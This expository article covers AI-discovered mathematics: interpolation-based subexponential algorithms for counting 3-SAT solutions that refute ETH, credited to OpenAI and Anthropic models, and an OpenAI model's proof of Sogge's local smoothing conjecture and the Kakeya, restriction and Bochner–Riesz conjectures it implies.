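Each clause gets a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of all the scores is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding up the products over all 2^n assignments gives the number of solutions. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each score is a polynomial. For example, the score of (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) is 1 − (1 − x₁)·x₂·(1 − x₃).

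Computing this sum directly requires an exhaustive search. It is much faster if the formula splits into parts that share no variables. Suppose there are 100 variables in two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both groups. We can then count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts, which means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100.

Hard formulas do not split like this. In a random 3-SAT formula, many clauses connect the two groups however we choose them. Earlier methods that divide a formula into parts count solutions in 2^(O(t)) time, where t is the treewidth of the graph that joins variables sharing a clause. For random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, t is almost always proportional to n, so these methods still take time exponential in n. On standard benchmark formulas with 250 variables, the decompositions that Dias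 and Lima found with a common heuristic had an average width of about 171.

Other methods did not depend on splitting, but they reduced the exponent by only a fixed fraction. They include the search algorithms behind the 1.307^n bound and Ryan Williams's polynomial method, which led to algorithms that solve systems of polynomial equations modulo 2 in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

### Interpolation on a toy formula

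The new algorithm changes the formula until it splits, then works back to the original count. It uses a parameter T to replace a variable in a clause, such as x₂, with a mixture such as (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. The clause is unchanged at T = 0, and at T = 1 it contains x₃ instead, which removes its connection to x₂. Different clauses can use different mixtures.

Let H(T) be the sum of products for the changed formula. H(0) is the number we want. For other values of T the scores need not be 0 or 1, so H(T) may not be a count, but it is still a polynomial in T. If we can compute H(T) at values of T where the formula splits, we can reconstruct the polynomial and find H(0).

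Dias and Lima illustrate this with the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). Only the second clause changes, with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ replacing x₂.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Score of first clause | Score of changed second clause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 − T | 1 − T |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 − T | 1 − T |
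| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to H(T) = 5 − 2T, so the original formula has five solutions.

The algorithm has to find this without checking all eight rows. At T = 1 the second clause is x₃ ∨ x₃, so the formula splits into the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}. The clause x₁ ∨ x₂ has three solutions and x₃ ∨ x₃ has one, so H(1) = 3 × 1 = 3.

To get from the value at T = 1 to the value at T = 0, we also need the slope of the line. When the variables are 0 or 1, the score of the second clause changes with T at the rate −x₂(1 − x₃). This rate involves both groups, but it is a product with one factor for each group, so we can still handle them separately. Two of the solutions of x₁ ∨ x₂ have x₂ = 1, and one value of x₃ makes 1 − x₃ equal to 1. The slope is therefore −(2 × 1) = −2. Since the value at T = 1 is 3, the value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

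Interpolation was already a familiar tool for studying counting problems. Leslie Valiant used polynomial identities in his 1979 work on the difficulty of these problems, and Radu Curticapean later used block interpolation to prove lower bounds. OpenAI's model used interpolation to get a faster algorithm.

### Where the saving comes from

In a large, tangled formula, no single value of T cuts every connection between the groups. The algorithm therefore lets a clause depend on another group, but only through a few totals, such as the number of true variables in that group. Once we fix all the totals, the groups are independent, but the algorithm has to try every combination of totals.

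Suppose that each variable occurs at most three times and that the mixtures have degree at most R in T. Then H has degree at most 3nR. If the algorithm uses P different values of T, it needs about q = 3nR/P derivatives at each one to determine H. (In the toy formula P was 1, and the only derivative was the slope.)

For each value of T, the work has three parts:

- **Counting within groups.** With r groups of at most 2n/r variables, this takes about 2^(2n/r) steps.
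- **Going through the totals.** The algorithm uses about n/(r log n) totals, and each takes at most a small power of n different values. That makes 2^(O(n/r)) combinations.
- **Computing derivatives.** The toy formula needed one extra product for its slope. In general the algorithm needs a sum for every choice of up to q variables, which comes to 2^(O(q log(n/q))) sums.

Smaller groups need more totals, and using fewer totals or fewer values of T means computing more derivatives. The difficult part of the proof is a construction that keeps all three costs low together. Up to constants, it achieves

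r ≈ √(log n)/(log log n)², P ≈ log n/log log n and R ≈ √(log n).

These sizes give the running time. The first two parts of the running time have exponents proportional to n/r, which is n(log log n)²/√(log n). For the third, q/n is about log log n/√(log n) and log(n/q) is proportional to log log n. Multiplying these two together and then by n gives an exponent of the same order.

The saving comes from r growing with n, which makes each group a shrinking fraction of the formula. But r grows very slowly. If we ignore constants and use natural logarithms, it reaches 10 only when n is around 10^(2,600,000). Dias and Lima give the sizes that the construction achieves but do not explain how the mixtures and totals are chosen.

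### From restricted formulas to all formulas

The argument so far assumes that each variable occurs at most three times. To reduce an arbitrary formula to this case, the algorithm first applies a version of the sparsification lemma that preserves counts. This produces a list of formulas. Brunner and colleagues explain that no assignment satisfies more than one of them, so their counts add up to the original count.

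The next step is a trick that Craig Tovey published in 1984. If a variable occurs s times, replace it with copies y₁ to y_s, one for each occurrence, and add the clauses

(¬y₁ ∨ y₂) ∧ (¬y₂ ∨ y₃) ∧ … ∧ (¬y_s ∨ y₁).

If one copy is true, the next must be true, and so on around the cycle, so all the copies have the same value. Each copy occurs three times, once in its original clause and twice in the cycle.

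A formula with many clauses needs many copies, and the extra variables cancel much of the saving. The exponent for 3-SAT is then n(log log n)^4/(log n)^(1/6), which is larger than before but still small enough to refute ETH.

A second form of the interpolation algorithm avoids most of this loss by replacing the clauses with parity tests. Each test takes a short list of clauses and checks whether the number of unsatisfied ones is even. The algorithm multiplies the tests together and discards terms divisible by a high power of two, so it only has to reconstruct polynomials of degree O(nR), even if the variables occur many more times than that in total. The tests come from error-correcting codes, but Dias and Lima do not describe that part of the construction in detail.

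The network algorithm in the appendix improves the bound again. Its network has a node for each clause, and equality tests connect the occurrences of each variable. The algorithm divides the network into 64 groups and works recursively until the pieces are small enough to sum directly. It also uses interpolation, but recovers the count only modulo a power of two, which is enough if that power is larger than 2^n, the largest possible count.

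For a network built from m clauses, the exponent is about m/√(log m). The algorithm uses this network directly when a formula has at most about n log log n clauses, which is why the general bound has an extra log log n. For denser formulas, it first applies parity tests.

| Version of the algorithm | Exponent, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Interpolation with clauses, any k-SAT formula | n(log log n)^(k+1)/(log n)^(1/(2k)) |
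| Interpolation with parity tests, any k-SAT formula | n(log log n)²/√(log n) |
| Network, any k-SAT formula | n log log n/√(log n) |
| Network, at most Dn clauses | n/√(log n) |

### How much further the method could go

Dias and Lima proved a limit on the version of interpolation that uses clauses directly. In the toy formula, x₂ has weight 1 − T in the second clause, and the connection disappears only where this weight is zero. Every occurrence of a variable has a similar weight, which equals 1 at T = 0.

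The product of all the weights is a polynomial that equals 1 at T = 0, and its degree is low enough for the algorithm's interpolation to recover it exactly. If more than q weights were zero at every value of T that the algorithm uses, the product and its first q derivatives would be zero at all of those values, and interpolation would give 0 at T = 0 instead of 1. So for at least one of those values, at most q occurrences lose their own variable, and a tangled formula remains hard to split there.

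This version therefore needs at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. The lower bound assumes that the algorithm evaluates each value of T roughly as described above. Even a simple chain of clauses, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) and so on, takes at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps, although an ordinary method can count its solutions in linear time. The lower bound does not cover parity tests or the network algorithm. Since 2^(c√n) is far below the current running time, even the simplest version may have a lot of room for improvement.

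The network algorithm uses only exhaustive search below Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima calculated that, even beyond that threshold, the time guaranteed by the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable stays above 2^n until the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2^(10^9). One inequality in the proof holds at the start of the recursion only when that number is at least 2^(2^85). These thresholds do not affect the theorem, which is about n going to infinity, and the manuscript allows for exhaustive search on smaller inputs.

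### What the Lean theorem covers

OpenAI's Lean theorem is about counting the solutions of formulas with a fixed clause length, written in a standard encoding. Popular AI, which read the notes published with the code, reports that the theorem bounds both a machine's running time and its tape space. The space bound is polynomial in the input length, and the time bound has the slightly larger exponent, with (log log n)² instead of log log n.

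This matches the bound for interpolation with parity tests, so the code probably formalizes that algorithm and not the network in the appendix. The restriction to a standard encoding should not matter, since a program can convert a formula between formats in polynomial time.

Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the formal statement the day after the announcement. He found that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not assess the natural-language proof. OpenAI has arranged for Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the proof.

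### Anthropic's independent disproof

Anthropic's model independently found an algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), posted on the mathematics site Hexagon on 27 October, attributes the core algorithm to an internal Claude research model that used 14 million output tokens and had no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The algorithm is deterministic, counts solutions and has its own Lean formalization. Hexagon labels the text as primarily AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts".

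The 14 million tokens are within Leech and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 20 million for an average result in OpenAI's 6 October release. OpenAI has not published its prompt for ETH, but Anthropic's result suggests that a model did not need a human hint.

The two general running times are the same, and Anthropic's method is close to OpenAI's network algorithm. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) describe how it works in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*. Each occurrence of a variable gets its own bit, and equality tests force the bits for the same variable to agree. The algorithm then groups the clauses into clusters, gives each cluster a table with one number for each setting of its bits, and combines the tables recursively.

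### Simpler proofs and follow-up work

By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that gave up the best running time for a simpler argument. Fortnow, writing on the Computational Complexity blog that day, recommended starting with O'Donnell's paper. He had not verified OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast".

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) reported on 28 November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas and say ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and turning sketches into formal arguments.

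Improving the running time has been harder. Brunner and colleagues discuss a family of hypotheses by Li, which state that SAT cannot be solved in 2^(L/(log L)^c) time, where L is the total number of literals in the formula. The new algorithms refute the hypothesis for every c below 1/2. The hypothesis was still open for c = 1/2 and above in November, so nobody had yet found a way to reduce the exponent by more than a factor of about √(log L). Papers from that month still cite the manuscript's 25 October version, which suggests that OpenAI had not needed to issue a correction.

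Researchers have had more success applying the algorithms to other problems. Goenka and Jhanwar used them to speed up the sum-check protocol, in which a powerful computer (the prover) convinces a weaker one (the verifier) that a formula has exactly K solutions. The verifier sends random numbers that the prover must use in the clause scores, so the prover has to compute weighted sums instead of ordinary counts. Both companies' algorithms can compute these sums because they do not require scores to be 0 or 1. For formulas with O(n) clauses, the prover's time falls from roughly 2^n to 2^(O(n/√(log n))), and the verifier's work stays the same.

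Counting can also be faster than listing. A biclique in a graph with two sides is a set of vertices from each side with every possible edge between them, and it is maximal if no vertex can be added. Some graphs on n vertices have about 2^(n/2) maximal bicliques, so any program that lists them needs at least that many steps. *Counting Maximal Bicliques in Large Sparse Bipartite Graphs by Degeneracy-Anchored Enumeration* (2026) expresses the number of maximal bicliques as the difference between two 4-SAT counts with O(n) variables each. The new algorithm can therefore count them in subexponential time.

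Some problems need a more careful translation. For example, the pointers that express connectivity add enough variables to cancel the saving. A manuscript of 29 October, cited in *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026), avoids this for connected dominating sets (connected sets of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in the set) by using a parity argument with only a linear number of variables. The resulting search is randomized.

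Molter used OpenAI's network theorem to obtain a partial result for k×k clique. Trying every choice of one vertex per row takes 2^(O(k log k)) time. The network theorem gives a 2^(o(k log k)) algorithm if only o(k√(log k)) pairs of rows have a missing edge between them. There are about k²/2 pairs of rows, so the algorithm covers only graphs in which nearly all pairs of rows are completely joined.

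## The local smoothing conjecture and the conjectures it implies

Sogge's conjecture is about solutions of the wave equation, the standard model of sound, light and vibrating membranes. If u(x, t) is the height of a wave at the point x and time t, the equation is

∂²u/∂t² = Δu,

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the d directions of space. In these units waves travel at speed 1.

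A thin circular ripple of radius 1.5 on a flat membrane, released from rest, splits into one ripple that moves outwards and one that moves inwards. A thin spherical shell of sound does the same in three dimensions. The inward wave gets taller as its radius shrinks, peaks at the centre at time 1.5 and then spreads out again. Local smoothing compares how strong this focusing can be at a single instant with how strong it can be on average over a stretch of time.

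### Measuring a focused wave

The L^p norm of a function f is (∫|f|^p dx)^(1/p). If f has height h on a region of volume V and is zero elsewhere, this equals h·V^(1/p). A wave of height 1 on a region of volume 1 therefore has norm 1 for every p. If the wave is squeezed into a volume of 1/10,000 and its height rises to 100, its L² norm is still 100 × 1/100 = 1, but its L⁴ norm is 100 × 1/10 = 10. Conservation of energy keeps the L² norm of our ripple roughly constant, so we can't use it to detect focusing. We can use the norms with p > 2, which give more weight to the peaks as p increases.

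Analysts measure the growth of these norms in derivatives. If a wave has frequency N, so that its ripples are about 1/N wide, taking a derivative multiplies its size by about N. A loss of s derivatives therefore means the later L^p norm can be about N^s times the initial one. The number s can be a fraction. To measure s derivatives of a general function in L^p, we multiply its component at each frequency ξ by (1 + |ξ|²)^(s/2) and then take the L^p norm of the result.

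We can work out the loss for the ripple. Suppose it starts with height 1 and thickness 1/N. Its volume is about 1/N, so its L^p norm is N^(−1/p). By the time it has shrunk to radius r, conservation of energy has raised its height to about r^(−(d−1)/2). At the focus, r is about 1/N, so the height is N^((d−1)/2) in a ball of volume N^(−d). Dividing the L^p norm there by the initial one gives a growth of

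N^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p)).

Peral and Miyachi proved that no wave loses more derivatives than this. For every p strictly between 1 and infinity, the loss at any fixed time is at most (d−1)|1/2 − 1/p| derivatives. When p is below 2, the worst case is the same ripple in reverse, because the norm grows as a focused wave spreads out.

### What averaging over time recovers

The ripple stays in focus only for a time of about 1/N. If we integrate the p-th power of its height over the times from 1 to 2 as well as over space, the focus contributes 1/N of what it would if it lasted the whole time. The norm is therefore smaller by a factor of N^(1/p), which is a gain of 1/p derivatives.

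Sogge conjectured that every wave gains almost this much. He came to the problem through circular maximal functions, which record the largest average of a function over circles around each point. In the form given in *Decoupling estimates in Fourier analysis* (2022), the conjecture concerns a wave that starts from rest with profile f and has no frequencies above N. For every p ≥ 2d/(d−1) and every ε > 0, the L^p norm over space and time is at most

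C · N^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/p + ε)

times the L^p norm of f, where C depends only on d, p and ε. For p between 2 and 2d/(d−1), the factor is just C·N^ε.

| Dimension d | p | Fixed-time loss | Gain from averaging | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last two columns leave out the arbitrarily small ε. In the plane with p = 4, the fixed-time loss is 1 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/4, and averaging over time removes all of it. A wave of frequency 10,000 can have an L⁴ norm about 10 times its initial size when it focuses, but the time-averaged growth factor increases more slowly than any fixed positive power of the frequency. In three dimensions, averaging also removes the whole loss at p = 3, where the loss is 2 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3.

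These are the critical exponents, p = 2d/(d−1). While the ripple's radius is between r and 2r, the ripple contributes an amount proportional to r^(d − (d−1)p/2) to the integral. At the critical p the power of r is zero, so each halving of the radius contributes equally. The radius halves about log N times before the ripple reaches the focus, so the norm grows by a factor of (log N)^(1/p). Xiangyu Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, uses this kind of example to show that some logarithmic loss at the critical exponent is unavoidable.

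The critical case is also the hardest. In *Sharp local smoothing estimates for Fourier integral operators*, Beltran, Hickman and Sogge (2018) explain that the estimates for every other p follow by interpolating between the critical estimate and two easy ones, at p = 2 and p = ∞. They also show that no gain larger than 1/p is possible.

*Problems on spherical maximal functions* (2025) describes a stronger conjecture by Heo, Nazarov and Seeger, that the ε is unnecessary when p is strictly above the critical exponent. They proved it for p ≥ 2 + 4/(d−3) in four or more dimensions. OpenAI's model proved its theorem with the ε, so the result does not include this stronger version.

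### Tubes that overlap

A single ripple is easy to analyse, but a general wave can focus partially in many places at once, so analysts cut it into wave packets. At frequency N, a packet is a train of parallel ripples that fills a tube of length 1 and width N^(−1/2) and travels along the tube's axis. Diffraction sets the width, because a packet of width w spreads sideways at an angle of about 1/(Nw), and a much narrower one would lose its shape before time 1.

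Packets can travel in about N^((d−1)/2) clearly different directions. For N = 10,000 in the plane, that means about 100 tubes, each 1/100 wide, with a total area of 1. Suppose the tubes are disjoint at time 0 and the wave has height 1 on each, so its L⁴ norm is 1. If the packets then move into a region of area 1/16, a typical point of the region lies in 16 tubes. If the packets have random signs, their heights add up to about √16 = 4, and the L⁴ norm is about 4 × (1/16)^(1/4) = 2.

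If a typical point lies in K tubes, the same calculation gives growth of about K^(1/2 − 1/p). The packets are as long as the time interval, so much of the overlap can last from time 1 to time 2, and averaging over time does little to reduce the growth. Local smoothing would therefore fail if K could grow like a fixed power of N.

The question of how much tubes in different directions can overlap goes back to 1917, when Sōichi Kakeya asked for the smallest area in which a needle of length 1 can turn through 180 degrees. As Terence Tao's survey *From rotating needles to stability of waves* explains, turning the needle about its midpoint takes an area of π/4, and a three-point turn takes π/8. Besicovitch proved that the needle can turn in an arbitrarily small area. His construction also leads to sets of zero area that contain a unit segment in every direction, now called Kakeya sets or Besicovitch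 sets.

The Kakeya conjecture is that such a set in d-dimensional space must still have dimension d. For Minkowski dimension, the simplest notion, this means that if we thicken the segments into tubes of width δ, then for every ε > 0 the tubes together fill a volume of at least cδ^ε, where c > 0 depends on ε and d. The overlap K then grows more slowly than any power of 1/δ.

In the plane, the tubes fill an area of at least a constant divided by log(1/δ), because two thin rectangles overlap very little unless they point in nearly the same direction. Besicovitch's construction achieves a logarithmic overlap, and Thomas Wolff used it to show that a wave can grow slightly for any p > 2 even after averaging over time. This is another reason for the ε in Sogge's conjecture. Wolff also observed that a counterexample to the Kakeya conjecture would make the growth much larger, contradicting local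 smoothing, so local smoothing in d dimensions implies the Kakeya conjecture in d dimensions.

### The chain through Bochner–Riesz and restriction

Local smoothing also implies Kakeya by a longer route, through two conjectures about the Fourier transform. The Fourier transform of f gives the amplitude f̂(ξ) of each frequency ξ in f, and the obvious way to rebuild f is to add up the frequencies with |ξ| ≤ R and let R grow. Riesz proved that on a line this converges in L^p whenever 1 < p < ∞. In 1971 Charles Fefferman proved that in higher dimensions convergence can fail for every p except 2. His counterexample uses the same tubes. The sharp cutoff at |ξ| = R sends part of each wave packet along the packet's axis, so packets from disjoint tubes overlap in a Besicovitch set.

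The pile-up is only logarithmic, so a softer cutoff might avoid the problem. The Bochner–Riesz conjecture is that if we multiply the component at each frequency ξ with |ξ| < R by (1 − |ξ|/R)^β, for any β > 0, the sums converge in L^p for all p between 2d/(d+1) and 2d/(d−1). Carleson and Sjölin proved this in two dimensions in 1972.

Sogge noticed that local smoothing implies Bochner–Riesz, and Yung writes out the argument in *Local smoothing implies spherical Bochner-Riesz*. By rescaling, we can take R = 1. The cutoff depends only on |ξ|, so a one-dimensional Fourier transform turns it into a combination of the functions e^(it|ξ|), with weights of about t^(−1−β) for large t. Over t units of time, the wave equation multiplies each frequency component of a wave moving one way in time by e^(it|ξ|), so the softened sum is a weighted combination of waves at different times.

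The weights at times from T to 2T add up to about T^(−β), so this part of the sum is roughly T^(−β) times an average over the interval. A wave of frequency 1 at time T is a rescaled wave of frequency T at time 1, so local smoothing at the critical exponent limits the growth of the average to T^ε. If we choose ε smaller than β, the contributions T^(ε−β) for T = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have a finite sum, which gives the bound we need.

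Stein's restriction conjecture is about whether the Fourier transform f̂ of a function f has meaningful values on a surface. A surface has zero volume, and for a general f in L^p, f̂ is defined only up to changes on sets of zero volume. Yet for some p > 1, f̂ has meaningful values on a sphere, though not on a flat plane.

Equivalently, the conjecture is that a sum of plane waves of frequency 1 over all directions, with any amplitudes of size at most 1, always has a finite L^p norm for p > 2d/(d−1). When all the amplitudes are equal, the sum decays like |x|^(−(d−1)/2), and its L^p norm is finite for exactly those p. If the frequencies lay on a flat plane instead of a sphere, moving perpendicular to the plane would change only the phase of the sum, so the sum would not decay in that direction.

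Tao proved that the Bochner–Riesz conjecture implies the restriction conjecture. At a distant point x, the Bochner–Riesz operator integrates f(y) against a factor that contains e^(i|x−y|). When y is near the origin, |x − y| is close to |x| − y·x/|x|, so integrating over y gives a term containing e^(i|x|) times f̂(x/|x|), the Fourier transform of f at the point of the unit sphere in the direction of x. An estimate for the operator's output therefore controls f̂ on the sphere.

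Beckner, Carbery, Semmes and Soria showed that the restriction conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture. We divide the sphere into small caps of width L^(−1/2), for a large L. The plane waves from one cap combine into a packet on a tube of length L and width L^(1/2), and we can move the tube anywhere by adjusting their phases. If a Kakeya set had dimension less than d, we could move the tubes into a region so small that the L^p norm would grow like a power of L. The restriction conjecture rules out such growth for p just above 2d/(d−1). Larry Guth notes that restriction implies the Kakeya conjecture for Hausdorff dimension, a stricter notion than Minkowski dimension.

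Nobody knows how to reverse the whole chain of implications. The Kakeya conjecture limits how many tubes can overlap, but the wave packets on those tubes also oscillate, and a proof of restriction has to control how they cancel. In 1991 Jean Bourgain showed how to turn progress on Kakeya into progress on Bochner–Riesz. According to Tao's survey, however, even a complete proof of the Kakeya conjecture would not have given all of Bochner–Riesz with the methods of the time.

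Local smoothing is probably harder than restriction too. Gan and Wu (2025) point out in *On local smoothing estimates for wave equations* that restriction estimates reached the exponent 2 + 4/(d−1) in the 1970s, while local smoothing estimates reached it only in 2014. They attribute part of the difficulty to how wave packets rescale. For the Schrödinger equation, where rescaling is simpler, Rogers proved that local smoothing is equivalent to restriction (for a paraboloid instead of a sphere).

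### Partial results before October 2026

Wolff obtained the first sharp gain around 2000, for p > 74 in the plane. He divided the wave into pieces, each covering a narrow range of directions, and bounded the norm of the wave in terms of the norms of the pieces. This method, now known as decoupling, requires little information about where the pieces interfere. Łaba and Wolff extended it to higher dimensions, and in 2014 Bourgain and Demeter proved the best possible version. Their result gives local smoothing for p ≥ 2(d+1)/(d−1), a threshold of 6 in the plane and 4 in three dimensions.

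Decoupling cannot prove local smoothing at p = 4 in the plane. Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this case in 2019 with a square function estimate. The square function at each point is the square root of the sum of the squares of the sectors, which is the typical height the wave would have if the sectors had random signs. They showed that the L⁴ norm of the wave is at most N^ε times the L⁴ norm of the square function. Combined with an earlier bound on the square function in terms of the initial wave, this estimate settled local smoothing in two dimensions.

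In higher dimensions, mathematicians made progress by combining decoupling with limits on how many wave packets can meet. Gan and Wu introduced wave packet density, which measures how concentrated the packets are at every scale. Gan, He, Li and Wu then improved the ranges of p in dimensions above three. The table gives the smallest p at which each method yields almost the full gain.

| Dimension | Conjectured | Bourgain and Demeter | Gan and Wu | Gan, He, Li and Wu |
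|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.73 | 2.67 |

Xiangyu Wang's *Wave Packet Density in Local Smoothing* (2026) lowers the four-dimensional value to 66/23, or about 2.87. An earlier version of the paper predates OpenAI's announcement, and Wang credits ChatGPT with simplifying and strengthening his argument.

More was known about the Kakeya conjecture. Davies proved it in the plane in only a couple of pages. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in three dimensions, as a consequence of a more general theorem about thin tubes. *Introduction to the proof of the Kakeya conjecture* (2025) states this theorem as follows. If no convex region contains tubes whose total volume is much more than the region's, then the number of tubes through a typical point in their union is less than any power of 1/δ.

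That left four dimensions as the first open case for Kakeya, and the known bounds there were weak. In *Restriction and Kakeya maximal estimates in R^4* (November 2025), Xi and Zhan proved a quantitative form of the conjecture at dimension 3.054. The full conjecture requires dimension 4. They also proved restriction and Bochner–Riesz estimates in four dimensions for p > 2 + 200/251 (about 2.80), while the conjectured range is p > 8/3 (about 2.67).

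| Conjecture | Dimensions settled before October 2026 | Dimensions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | 2 | 3 and above |
| Bochner–Riesz | 2 | 3 and above |
| Restriction | 2 | 3 and above |
| Kakeya | 2 and 3 | 4 and above |

OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, so all the cases in the last column are now theorems.

### Curved spaces

The conjecture above is for flat space. Sogge's conjecture can also be stated for curved spaces, where wave packets travel along geodesics (the curved counterparts of straight lines), but it can be false there with the same exponents. Minicozzi and Sogge found curved three-dimensional spaces on which almost the full gain of 1/p fails for every p below 10/3, whereas the threshold in flat space is 3. Beltran and colleagues add that these spaces can be arbitrarily close to flat.

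The counterexamples work because geodesics can be packed more tightly than straight lines. In a related example of Bourgain's, a large family of parabolas in three-dimensional space fits inside a two-dimensional surface. Hong Wang and Zahl proved that straight segments pointing in every direction cannot fit inside such a surface.

The conjecture for curved spaces therefore starts at a higher exponent. In odd dimensions this is 2 + 8/(3d−3), and Gan, He, Li and Wu proved that version. In even dimensions it is 2 + 8/(3d−2). For d = 2 this equals 4, the same as in the plane, and *Square function estimates and Local smoothing for Fourier Integral Operators* (2020) settles that case. In four dimensions the conjecture starts at 2.8, which is still below Xiangyu Wang's 2.87. OpenAI's theorem does not close this gap because it covers only flat space.

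The exponents below the curved threshold were hard to reach even in flat space. A method that works equally well on curved spaces cannot go below 10/3 in three dimensions, because the result is false below that exponent on some of them. Xiangyu Wang found a further problem with the wave packet density method by constructing packets tangent to a hyperboloid that overlap heavily, even though their density is about that of a single packet. The method's main estimate is therefore false in flat space for every p between the critical exponent and the curved threshold. The remaining cases needed a different way to control overlapping waves, which OpenAI's model found in an auxiliary differential equation.

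## How local smoothing was proved in all dimensions

OpenAI's model proved local smoothing by bounding an energy, an auxiliary quantity built from the wave, instead of counting tubes. It showed that this energy cannot be large between times 1 and 2 unless it was already fairly large at time 0. Where the energy is comparable to a power of the wave's L^p norm, bounding the energy also bounds the wave. The account below mostly follows Xiangyu Wang's November 2026 exposition for analysts.

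### The theorem

The theorem is Sogge's conjecture in full. It covers every dimension d ≥ 2 and every finite p ≥ 2, including the critical exponent 2d/(d−1), with a loss of max(0, (d−1)/2 − d/p) + ε derivatives for any ε > 0. It allows ε = 0 only at p = 2.

Nearly all of the proof concerns waves with frequencies near a single value N, at the critical exponent. The model proved a sharper bound for these waves, in which the norm grows by at most a constant times (log N)^(2/p). In three dimensions with N = 10,000, ignoring constants, (log N)^(2/3) is about 4.4, while the fixed-time loss N^(1/3) is about 21.5. The focusing ripple forces a loss of (log N)^(1/p), so the true power of the logarithm is between 1/p and 2/p.

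OpenAI had an earlier result on the problem. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* (2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript on critical local smoothing in three dimensions, dated 24 September. The headline of 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), roughly "Wang's conjecture, cleared by AI overnight" (referring to Hong Wang), is therefore a little misleading. Neither 爱范儿 nor 杨 mentions the September manuscript, so it is unclear whether the model had access to it in October.

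### Filtering a wave by direction

The proof requires a way to isolate the part of a wave that travels in roughly one direction. In the one-dimensional wave e^(iξx), replacing x by x − iq, where q is real, gives e^(ξq) · e^(iξx). This imaginary shift leaves the oscillation unchanged and multiplies its size by e^(ξq), which depends on the frequency ξ.

In higher dimensions the model shifts space and time together by an imaginary amount along a light ray, the path of a signal moving at speed 1. A wave travelling along the ray keeps its size. The size of a wave travelling at a small angle θ to the ray is multiplied by about e^(−Nsθ²/2), where s measures how large the shift is. With N = 10,000 and s = 1, this factor is about 0.61 for an angle of 0.01 and about 0.000004 for an angle of 0.05. The shift therefore separates directions as finely as wave packets do when s = 1, but hardly at all when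 s = 1/N.

The shifts then become coordinates. Each coordinate of space and time gets two auxiliary ones, for a total of 3(d+1), or 12 for a wave in three-dimensional space. At each point of this larger space, the model uses products of the filtered waves to define a matrix that Wang calls the current. This matrix is positive semidefinite, and each of its columns has zero divergence, like the flow of an incompressible fluid.

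The diagonal entry for time, the density μ, is essentially the squared size of the filtered wave. The model adds the waves before squaring, so two waves that cancel at a point contribute nothing to μ there. Since the columns have zero divergence, any change in μ over time must come from a flow in the other coordinates.

### The auxiliary equation

Two of the auxiliary coordinates belong to time. Together they give a point τ in a plane, whose distance from zero is s. If we fix t and τ, 3d coordinates remain. On a region that is bounded in the auxiliary ones, the model solves

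det H(B + φ) = λμ, with φ = 0 on the boundary.

Here φ is the unknown, B is a fixed background function and λ is the constant N^(30d). H is a d×d matrix of second derivatives whose entries are quaternions, numbers with one real part and three imaginary parts. The determinant of H is the product of its d eigenvalues, all of which must be positive. An equation that prescribes such a determinant is called a Monge–Ampère equation.

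For waves in the plane we can write it without quaternions. The six remaining coordinates form two triples, each with one coordinate of the plane and its two auxiliary partners. If ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients in the two triples and ψ = B + φ, the equation is

(∇₁·∇₁ψ)(∇₂·∇₂ψ) − (∇₁·∇₂ψ)² − |∇₁×∇₂ψ|² = λμ.

The wave equation is unchanged. The wave enters only through μ on the right-hand side, and the model solves a separate problem for each t and τ.

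The critical exponent comes from counting eigenvalues. The background B contributes one eigenvalue of size about λ, so the product of the other d−1 must be about μ. If they are equal, each is about μ^(1/(d−1)). The eigenvalues measure how sharply φ curves. Since φ is zero on the boundary and negative inside, its graph is shaped like a bowl with depth −φ. For a given width, this depth is also proportional to μ^(1/(d−1)). The energy is the integral of depth times density.

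| Dimension | Depth | Depth × density | Power of the wave's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | μ | μ² | 4 |
| 3 | μ^(1/2) | μ^(3/2) | 3 |
| 4 | μ^(1/3) | μ^(4/3) | 8/3 |

The last column is the critical exponent 2d/(d−1). In three dimensions, for example, doubling the height of the wave multiplies μ by 4 and the depth by 2, so the energy rises by a factor of 8, or 2³. Without the background, all d eigenvalues would share the density and the exponent would be too low.

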